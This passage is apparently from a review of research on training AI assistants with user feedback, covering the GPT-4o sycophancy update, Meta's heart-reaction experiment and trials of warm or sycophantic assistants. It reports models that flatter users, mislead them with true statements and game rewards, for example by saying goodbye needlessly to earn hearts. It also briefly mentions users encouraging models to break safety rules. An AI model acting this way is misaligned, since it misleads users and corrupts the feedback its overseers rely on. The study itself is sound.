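Some of the most harmful replies contained no false statements, so a fact-checker looking only for those would miss them. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, as when an adviser praises a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risk. It was associated with a loss of 0.49 points of true utility before training. After training the loss was 0.89 points, more than for any other kind of misleading language measured.

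These large effects occurred in a shop where the customer could not check anything before rating. On two sets of questions outside the shop, the same kinds of misleading language became only about 4% to 10% more frequent.

### When the simulated future is wrong

Hindsight feedback depends on the simulated outcome people see, but random errors in that outcome do limited damage. Suppose a simulator reports the wrong result 20% of the time, regardless of what the adviser said. A suitable television would then look suitable in 80% of cases and an unsuitable one in 20%, so people would still prefer honest advice in most comparisons. This fits the finding that a smaller, less accurate simulator worked nearly as well.

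A consistent error in the simulator is more serious. To apply the method to the woman with the angry manager, a developer would have to simulate her week. If the simulator predicts that quarrels at work will resolve themselves, it will predict a good week for her after she says nothing to her manager, and training will favour the reply that soothed her into saying nothing. Nobody can look up how her week would go, as they can look up facts about a television.

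Even an accurately simulated outcome can omit information needed to judge the advice. Liang and colleagues describe a shopper who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The adviser trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 without mentioning a suitable one for $770. The shopper learned only that the purchase met the requirement, so the omission was not penalized. Real hindsight has the same gap, as it did for the mothers who praised their debriefing after six months.

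Some evidence suggests that the simulated shoppers behaved realistically. For each of ten scenarios, the researchers asked 30 people which of two stores they preferred, and the majority agreed with the simulated shopper every time. This result is encouraging but compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%, and a choice between stores is much easier to simulate than a person's experience of a bad week.

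### Training on later results

Several papers from 2026 call for more attention to long-term effects on users. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training should account for long-term effects on skills, relationships and independence. *Position* (2026) asks companies to offer at least one optional mode designed for users' long-term well-being, in which the assistant would explain its objections and the user could overrule them.

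Tutoring is a natural place to start because a test can measure the result. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards a tutor for what a simulated student can do alone afterwards. This favoured teaching over giving answers only if the researchers measured learning in a suitable way. The reward also gave the tutor no reason to encourage the student or build rapport. Real students stop learning if they give up, so a tutor for them would probably also need some reward for keeping them comfortable.

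*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 770 high school students. An algorithm chose each student's next problem, using signs of mastery in their code edits and their chats with a chatbot tutor. Scores on an end-of-semester exam rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The algorithm learned from quick signals, and the exam separately measured whether using them had improved students' learning. The algorithm did not train the chatbot's replies, so the trial can't show how an outcome-based reward would affect a conversation.

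Training for counselling models is further from separating approval and outcome. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) rewards a model with up to 1 point when a simulated client's mood improves. Moving the counselling forward adds 0.5 points, or 2.5 if the client's mood score is above 70. The same progress therefore adds five times as many points when the client feels good, which could discourage the uncomfortable steps that treatments such as exposure therapy require. *PsychAgent* (2026) extracts skills from conversations that span several sessions and trains them into the model. This gives the model a longer record to learn from, but the record doesn't measure how the client lives between sessions.

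In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected later ratings from real users but did not train a model on them. Their browser extension prompts users for a rating after a chat about something like travel or shopping. When it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation by email, it prompts them to say whether they would now rate the chat differently.

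Eight people used it for two weeks, producing 182 chats and 71 follow-ups. Trust changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.045), and most of the changes were downward. Participants said they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options. The evidence is weak because users rated six qualities, and even if none had changed, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one result that strong. Asking people whether they have changed their mind may also suggest that they should have.

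Later ratings are also noisier, since much besides the chat affects a person's week. If a better reply raised the share of users who have a good week from 50% to 52%, a company would need about 9,800 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Cursor's reported pace of one new model every five hours, the company would also have replaced the version being rated more than 30 times by the end of that week.

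## What happened when companies used thumbs and reactions

In the training experiments, researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all published accounts of live products, where real users make that choice. These accounts describe how users' thumbs and hearts affected the product or what they revealed about it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined the promising ones. According to OpenAI, the April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

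As well as flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It might have encouraged the woman with the angry manager to resign that night.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

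Changes that each look harmless can have this effect when combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose the starting model flatters users 30% of the time, a candid reply earns 0.2 points more reward than a flattering one, and β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.1. Training to the optimum then reduces flattery to 5%. Suppose engineers also have three possible changes to the reward, each of which moves the gap 0.1 points towards flattery. If they make only one, the candid reply still scores higher and the trained model flatters 14% of the time. Making all three gives the flattering reply the higher score and raises the rate to 54%.

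Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no launch test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

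The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would help when a user's relief fades by morning, but long-term satisfaction is still an opinion, and six months later the mothers in Melbourne were still satisfied with their debriefing.

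OpenAI also changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty can block a release even if the A/B test looks good. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

These posts are good evidence of how OpenAI made its decision, especially since the company admits in them that it overrode its own testers, but they are weaker evidence of what the thumbs reward did. The A/B test compared the whole update with the old model, so it couldn't separate the effect of the thumbs reward from that of the other changes. To do that, OpenAI would have had to train one version without the thumbs reward and another with the thumbs reward as the only change. Neither post includes such a comparison or the weight given to the thumbs reward.

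### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The version they wanted back no longer included the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months before, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes even that version as known for a people-pleasing style.

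OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and led to settings that let users choose how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. OpenAI retired GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure covers all users, it understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

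TechRadar's *OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again* reported renewed anger. Eight months later, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign to save GPT-4o was still going. One supporter had just proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model so people could keep it without the company having to run it.

In some ways these protests are better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the protesters had used the model for months and some had built working habits around it. But they were a small and unusually committed group, and missing the model doesn't show that it was good for them. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes users mourning a much later model than GPT-4o and calling its replacement inferior, so some of the anger may come from losing a familiar tool.

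OpenAI still relies on user feedback. Its *Model Release Notes* say that GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, problems that benchmarks don't always detect. User preferences also influence the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the rules as a public framework, and OpenAI adds that they have changed as it learned more about what users prefer and need. Written rules can limit the effect of a reward based on clicks, as long as OpenAI doesn't gradually change the rules to fit the same preferences.

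### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions isolates the effect of user feedback much better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same for all three. Meta then randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

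The table shows the results that Han and colleagues report. Hearts per million messages are calculated from the published rates.

| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
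| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The moderate version therefore earned 9.7% more hearts than the version without a heart reward, and the aggressive one earned 28% more. Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to only 280 more hearts per million messages. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The moderate version's gain could be due to chance, which is a much less plausible explanation for the aggressive version's gain.

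The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the other model.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often use hearts to end a chat. The models trained on hearts learned to end chats before users wanted to. The moderate version answered one greeting by saying how nice the conversation had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to another user who had typed gibberish.

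The goodbyes probably accounted for few of the extra hearts. If replies with "bye" still received twice the average number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone. Repeated goodbyes are a convenient warning sign because they are easy to count, but removing them would leave most of the change in place.

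The aggressive version scored 0.25 points lower on helpfulness than the version without a heart reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means annotators would prefer the less helpful reply about 44% of the time. This is a modest loss, though the scores are another model's predictions, not ratings from people who needed the help. Han and colleagues describe the loss as 16% for the aggressive version and 4% for the moderate one, but only the gaps between reward scores are meaningful.

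The safety results are less clear. Violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions trained on hearts, and false refusals fell slightly. The heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only marginally, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

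They suggest, but did not test, rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn credit at the natural end of a chat but not in response to a greeting.

### The case for hearts, and the problem with retention

Han and colleagues chose hearts because they wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to whether people kept using the product. They examined new users' reactions on their first day and checked who was still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how much each person had used the chatbot on the first day.

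| Ten-point increase in a user's first-day rate of | Change in the odds of staying |
|---|---|
| Hearts | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

All three associations are statistically significant and in the expected direction. This is some evidence that clicks reflect more than a user's reaction in the moment. But people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so the associations don't show that earning more hearts makes anyone stay.

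Even if the link between hearts and staying were causal, the effect would be tiny at the rates in the experiment. If the rate means hearts per message, the aggressive version raised it by 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

The researchers also tested whether their predictor could forecast live reactions. They used it to score ten earlier models on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared the scores with the change in hearts when Meta tried each model on users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation.

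This result supports using the predictor to forecast hearts before a release. But Meta had not trained any of the ten models to earn hearts, so the correlation can't show how well the predictor works once a model has learned to exploit its weaknesses. Predicted and actual hearts did rise together in the three-way test, though. Han and colleagues warn that the predictor mainly captures positive tone.

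A company might try to avoid these problems by training on retention directly. Han and colleagues list this as a future possibility, though they found that distant outcomes like retention are much harder to predict from a reply.

Higher retention can also mean that an assistant helped fewer people. In an invented example, 1,000 people with a worry use each of two versions of an assistant. The next week, 30% of those whose worry has gone return, as do 70% of those who are still worried. The first version resolves the worry for 600 people, so 180 of them and 280 of the others return, or 46% of its users. The second version resolves it for only 500, and 50% of its users return, so a company that chose by retention would release the second version.

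A programmer who returns to an assistant every day probably does so because its code works. Retention is a better guide for a tool people regularly use for new tasks than for help with a problem they hope to leave behind.

### A second Meta team uses signals more cautiously

*CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's project to make chat characters more engaging, went through 15 versions of its model. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators, and predictors of user signals played a supporting role. Meta ran a seven-day A/B test on each of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024. The tests measured engagement breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much active users interacted with them).

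Seven of the eight versions improved on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12, which had almost no change in breadth and a 2.9% fall in depth.

A reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, version 12 won only 43.7% of the time. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes version 12's failure to overfitting, meaning that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model no longer scored reliably. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

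Version 12 is therefore weak evidence against thumbs in particular. The report doesn't attribute the failure specifically to them, and the model was also using far more emoji than usual. Emoji can't fully explain the failure either, because their use had already risen sharply in version 11, which increased depth by 18.2%. Some of the emoji use came from the conversations used in training rather than the reward. When the team removed all emoji from the text that the reward model saw, the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages.

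The team's stronger evidence against training directly on user signals is a list of four faults it found in the predictors.

| What the team observed | Resulting fault in the predictor |
|---|---|
| Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and click after the final answer | It favours long answers over questions |
| Users tend to click at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common | It favours flattery |
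| The balance of positive and negative reactions varies by use, for example between romantic role-play and image generation | It can score the kind of chat instead of the reply |
| Satisfaction earlier in the chat colours the prediction | It gives the latest reply credit or blame for earlier ones |

The fault with clarifying questions matters for personal advice. Asking the woman exactly what her manager had said might be the most useful thing an assistant could do, but she would be unlikely to give a question a thumbs-up. The fault at the end of chats closely resembles what Han and colleagues found with hearts and goodbyes, so it is less likely that either result was a fluke of one product.

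In a small study, the predictors for the thumbs-up and for continuing the chat largely gave higher scores to the same versions as the annotators' reward model did. The team kept these two predictors but used them only to help rank candidate replies. It then added the best reply to each prompt to the training examples if that reply scored high enough.

Ranking limits the damage a faulty score can do in one round. If a model writes one kind of flattering reply 1% of the time, and the scores always favour it, that kind of reply will win among eight candidates at most about 8% of the time. Training directly on the score has no such limit. But the effect of ranking can build up over many rounds, each starting from the previous round's model. Han and colleagues' heart training also repeatedly chose the best of four replies, and it still produced the needless goodbyes.

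Version 12 failed its A/B tests because people used it less. A version that people used more would have passed, even if it left them lonelier or more dependent.

### Reading reactions in the chat itself

Since so few people click feedback buttons, other researchers look for feedback in what users write next. A reply like "I asked for three examples" is more informative than a thumbs-down because it identifies what was wrong.

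In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, researchers read every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. More than half of the messages in the later turns contained feedback on the previous reply. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o mini could detect this feedback automatically. It found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

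Praise was also an unreliable signal to reward. In the Chatbot Arena collection, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and the users were encouraging it to continue. In the other collection, requests that led to praise were better written than average, which suggests that people were often praising good answers to demanding questions. A training method that counts all praise as success can't distinguish these cases.

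The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints and had a stronger model rewrite the disappointing replies to address them. Training on these rewrites improved performance on a set of short questions but not on longer and more complex ones. A reward model compared the rewritten replies with new ones that the stronger model had written without seeing the complaint. It preferred the rewritten reply 48% of the time when given the complaint and 19% of the time when not. A reply that addresses one user's complaint may thus look worse to a judge who knows only the original request.

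*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) learns from complaints without a separate judge. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and objects. The method then compares how likely the model finds each word of its reply with and without knowledge of the objection:

signal = ln(probability knowing the objection) − ln(probability without it)

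Suppose the objection reduces the probability of continuing after "yes" from 80% to 10%. The signal is ln(0.1 / 0.8), or about −2.1, so training makes the extra words less likely.

The method suits complaints about format, because the user knows what they asked for. It could backfire when the user is wrong. If someone objects to a correct answer about muscle and fat, and the model would give in after reading the objection, training would teach it to agree with the user's mistake from the start.

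*UPSHIFT* (2026) explicitly assumes that users who correct an assistant are, on average, trying to get a reply that satisfies them more, and it defines its goal as increasing the user's subjective satisfaction. That is a reasonable goal for the layout of a report. But a user seeking reassurance about a headache may also push for a more satisfying reply, and get one that doesn't help them.

Filtering can remove some polite reactions. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a language model to check whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result, which excludes hedging, sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort. If the verdict is clear, the model scores the assistant's attempt from 0 (wrong) to 100 (exactly right). This filter would still accept a sincere "that's exactly what I needed" from someone who feels better only for an evening.

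Shopping assistants have an advantage because companies can see what users buy. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) treats behaviour such as buying as reliable evidence of the outcome, but notes that it is sparse and arrives late, so the system also learns from comments in the chat, including criticism, product comparisons and plain rejections. A purchase shows that a recommendation persuaded someone, but the buyer may not be glad of it a month later, as the simulated shoppers who bought unsuitable televisions illustrate.

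### What Claude users rate highly

Anthropic has compared users' ratings with the content of the conversations they rated. Sharma and colleagues examined Claude conversations for three risks. A conversation might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. It might replace the user's values, as when Claude tells the user whether their partner is a good person. Or it might take over important actions, as when Claude writes a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. The researchers call these risks disempowerment potential, because a transcript usually shows only that harm was possible.

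Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from none to severe on each risk. In a validation test, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. Severe risks were rare in ordinary use, and the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind.

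Assistants most often distorted users' beliefs by validating what they already thought, and the most common subject was another person's state of mind. An assistant would fit this pattern if it assured the woman that her manager had meant to humiliate her, because it can't know what the manager intended.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at the more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated conversations. This was true of all three risks and consistent across subjects such as health and relationships.

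When a transcript contained signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings varied with the type of harm. Users who had taken on false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, and most continued to express those beliefs rather than regret. Users who appeared to have acted against their own values or accepted judgments that weren't theirs gave ratings well below average. Some of them had sent messages drafted by Claude and then written things like "it wasn't me".

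This contrast suggests that people rate a conversation badly once they realize it has hurt them, and well if they never find out. But part of the contrast results from the method. The researchers identified many of these cases by expressions of regret in the chat, and someone who has just complained to Claude is likely to click thumbs-down. Users who regretted a message but never returned to say so would have been counted in the other group, perhaps with a thumbs-up from the day they sent it.

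The higher ratings also don't prove that risky replies cause approval. People who hand decisions to Claude may be more trusting and quicker to praise whatever it writes. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which message pleased the user.

Risky conversations also became a larger share of rated conversations over time, especially from about June 2025. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or newer models may have behaved differently. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes for users to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of what they rated.

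### What a preference model does with the same choice

High ratings for risky conversations would matter most if a reward model trained on them scored risky replies higher. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers began with 3,600 invented conversations in which a user invited a risky reply, for instance by asking Claude to make a moral judgment for them. They encouraged a model to give such replies and kept the 360 conversations that most often produced them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model labelled which replies were disempowering. The researchers had the preference model choose the best reply from increasingly large sets, as in Shapira and colleagues' test of sycophancy.

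When the preference model chose from more replies, the share of disempowering ones it picked changed little. The researchers also simulated one judge that always avoided such replies and another that always chose them, and the real model's results were far from both.

So this preference model did not show the pull one might expect from users' ratings. Its training in honesty and harmlessness may have offset that pull, as OpenAI's primary reward had apparently done before the April update. But the model did not correct the problem either, so an assistant trained on it would probably keep whatever tendency it started with.

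The test has two weaknesses. The researchers chose prompts to provoke bad replies, so the results may not apply to ordinary chats. The model that labelled the replies was also inconsistent. It sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and sometimes labelled the same advice acceptable only when it ended with a phrase such as "but you know best". These errors would make a real preference harder to detect.

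### Combining the three kinds of evidence

Incident reports can include details that no experiment on users would record, such as testers' doubts and managers' reasons for ignoring them. But each report usually covers one case where several things changed at once, and companies write them mainly when something has gone visibly wrong. An A/B test can show what a single change caused, but only for the outcomes the company chose to measure. Logs record harms that nobody thought to measure in advance, but they can't show what caused them.

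A company could combine the last two by training one version of an assistant with a thumbs reward and one without, assigning users to them at random, and having a model grade the resulting conversations for the risks that Sharma and colleagues studied. Because only the reward would differ, any difference in how often risky conversations occurred would be an effect of training on thumbs.

The test would have to be large because the worst conversations are rare. If 0.076% of conversations carry a severe risk of distorting beliefs, the company would need about 570,000 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth increase in that rate. A large company could run such a test, since each version in Han and colleagues' test received at least a million prompts. OpenAI's small A/B test could easily have missed such an increase even if the company had been looking for it.

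Grading the conversations still wouldn't show what users did after closing the app. To learn whether the woman spoke to her manager or slept better, someone would have to ask her later, as researchers have done in randomised trials that follow assistant users for weeks.

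## Trials that follow assistant users for weeks

Researchers have to follow up with users to learn how they are doing a week after a chat. Several teams have now done this with thousands of assistant users, usually after randomly assigning them to different assistants or activities. Most of these trials also recorded how people felt straight after each chat, so researchers can compare the early answers with the later ones.

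### A lift in mood after one chat

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people talked to a chatbot about subjects such as gratitude, guilt or a time they had felt depressed, and another 193 wrote about the same subjects in a journal. After each subject, everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100. The chatbot users rated themselves happier on nine of the twelve subjects, and the difference was largest for the gloomiest ones. The chatbot usually wrote more positively than the user, and people discussing something painful gradually became more positive themselves.

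Participants rated their own happiness, not the chatbot, so politeness is a less likely explanation than it would be for a thumbs-up. Timing may explain part of the difference. Journal writers spent about a minute on each subject and chatbot users about five, so the journal writers gave their ratings sooner after recalling something painful. The researchers also did not ask again later, so the data do not show whether any improvement in mood lasted ten minutes or a week.

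### Four weeks with warmer and cooler assistants

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) questioned users repeatedly. They studied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, in which an assistant jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences of its own and acts as if it is invested in the user. They found a pattern in a Llama model's internal numbers that corresponds to this behaviour, and added or subtracted different amounts of it as the model wrote to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm.

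The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of these versions and to a topic, either personal and emotional matters or UK politics. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones. Differences are in percentage points of each scale unless marked SD (standard deviations).

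| Measure | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood straight after a chat | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

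The warm versions' advantage shrank because their users found them a little less engaging with each session, while users of the cold versions gradually came to like theirs more. The small improvement in mood also faded over the month. A company that asked people to choose after one conversation would have measured the 11-point advantage and trained on it.

Users' judgments of helpfulness were more stable, and they rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout the month. Asking how useful the chat was would therefore have misled the company less than asking how engaging it was. People preferred the moderately warm version to the warmest one, so ratings would not have favoured ever-increasing warmth. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly cooler than the version people preferred.

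### Liking, wanting and saying goodbye

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two normally go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy much. Kirk and colleagues suspected that warm assistants could separate the two in the same way.

The main measure of wanting was how sad participants felt each week when their conversations ended. This sadness rose by about two points a week on average, and slightly faster with warmer versions of the assistant, even as those versions became less engaging. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at the end of a routine.

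Because these answers are self-reports, the researchers added a behavioural test. At the end of the study, participants could finish straight away or spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant. After a month of conversations, 44% chose to say goodbye. They reported more sadness than those who finished straight away (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100).

Some people say goodbye to a machine out of politeness, so the researchers ran a second trial for comparison, in which 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the final survey a month later. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high among people who had conversations for a month, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-conversation group said goodbye. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Warm versions overall did not produce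 significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, although the moderately warm version produced the most.

The researchers also classified each person by how their liking and wanting had changed. They found that 23% wanted the assistant more while liking it less, which they call a sign of dependency forming. Across the sample, about 68% of people wanted the assistant more over time and 41% liked it less. The 23% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated.

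The randomized comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the worrying pattern. The effect was larger when people discussed emotional matters with a warm version, at about one more in every 11.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

Warmth differs from sycophancy, since an assistant can be friendly and still disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues tested sycophancy over three weeks with 1,364 US adults. They randomly assigned participants to an assistant that affirmed their views, a neutral one that gave several perspectives, a challenging one, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, often about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

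People rated the sycophantic assistant as more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, and felt better after using it. Their sense that it understood them grew over the three weeks, whereas the appeal of Kirk and colleagues' warm versions did not. But the sycophantic group became no more humble about their opinions than the neutral group, and felt no better understood by other people. Their emotional well-being did not differ from that of the other groups with an assistant.

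The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their social lives, rating their real-world interactions 5.51 out of 7 on average, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so a random member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random member of the neutral group about 56% of the time. The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, which makes the result less secure than a main finding.

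The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the change seems to be in how those interactions felt. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling easily understood by an assistant raises the standard by which users judge friends and family. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand them would take more effort.

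For the woman with the angry manager, this could mean that talking to her sister starts to feel like hard work. She might keep giving the assistant a thumbs-up, and the company wouldn't learn from those clicks that talking to her sister had become harder.

### Advice that felt worse than small talk

An immediate report can also make a conversation look worse than it later turns out to be. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tracked 2,302 UK adults after a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies.

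Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than people who had discussed hobbies, because thinking about a troubled marriage for 20 minutes is less pleasant than talking about gardening. Two to three weeks later, the difference had disappeared. A company that chose between the two kinds of conversation by how people felt at the end would have favoured hobbies, even though they had no lasting advantage on this measure.

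The dip is relative to the hobby group, so people who got advice weren't necessarily worse off than before. The trial had no group without a chat, so it can't show whether either conversation helped, only that personal advice had no lasting advantage over small talk with the same model.

This is surprising because 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said at follow-up that they had followed the advice, and the rate stayed above 60% even for high-stakes advice. But 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice from their chat. The 16-percentage-point difference is better evidence of the advice's influence than the 75.6%, because some people in both groups may have said yes to look cooperative. Luettgau and colleagues mention social desirability and faulty memory as possible problems.

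Some first-day answers were informative, as people who said right after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. Users largely control whether they follow advice, while how they feel three weeks later depends on many other things.

People who followed the advice also improved more and were more likely to say it had made them feel better. The same was true of people who followed advice from a chat about hobbies. Someone ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons, so neither result shows that the advice worked.

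### Loneliness and daily use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a 28-day trial of ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 981 people who completed it. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

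By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the time of year could explain both changes. Participants who used it longest each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. That is a correlation, and people having a bad month may turn to a chatbot more often.

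The differences between the randomly assigned groups were tiny. Voice users were a little less lonely than text users. People given personal topics were a little lonelier than those with a free choice, but also less dependent on the chatbot. The researchers adjusted these comparisons for time spent talking. Because the assigned version affected that time, the adjustment can introduce bias that random assignment would otherwise have prevented.

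A smaller trial of first-semester students included groups that did not use a chatbot, which the trial by Fang and colleagues lacked. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 students to spend two weeks chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, texting a student they did not know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but over the two weeks, chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. Loneliness fell only among students who texted another student, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

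Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so anyone rating the messages might have expected Sam to help more. The lead author suggests that people also need a chance to give support. The researchers add that their students had many chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might help someone isolated more, such as an elderly person.

Ratings of an assistant can rise even as the novelty wears off. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people talked with an assistant about relationships on each of five days. They felt closer to the assistant and found it more useful and competent as the week went on. These ratings did not differ significantly between assistants that had access to earlier chats, a profile of the user from a long survey, or no information about the user.

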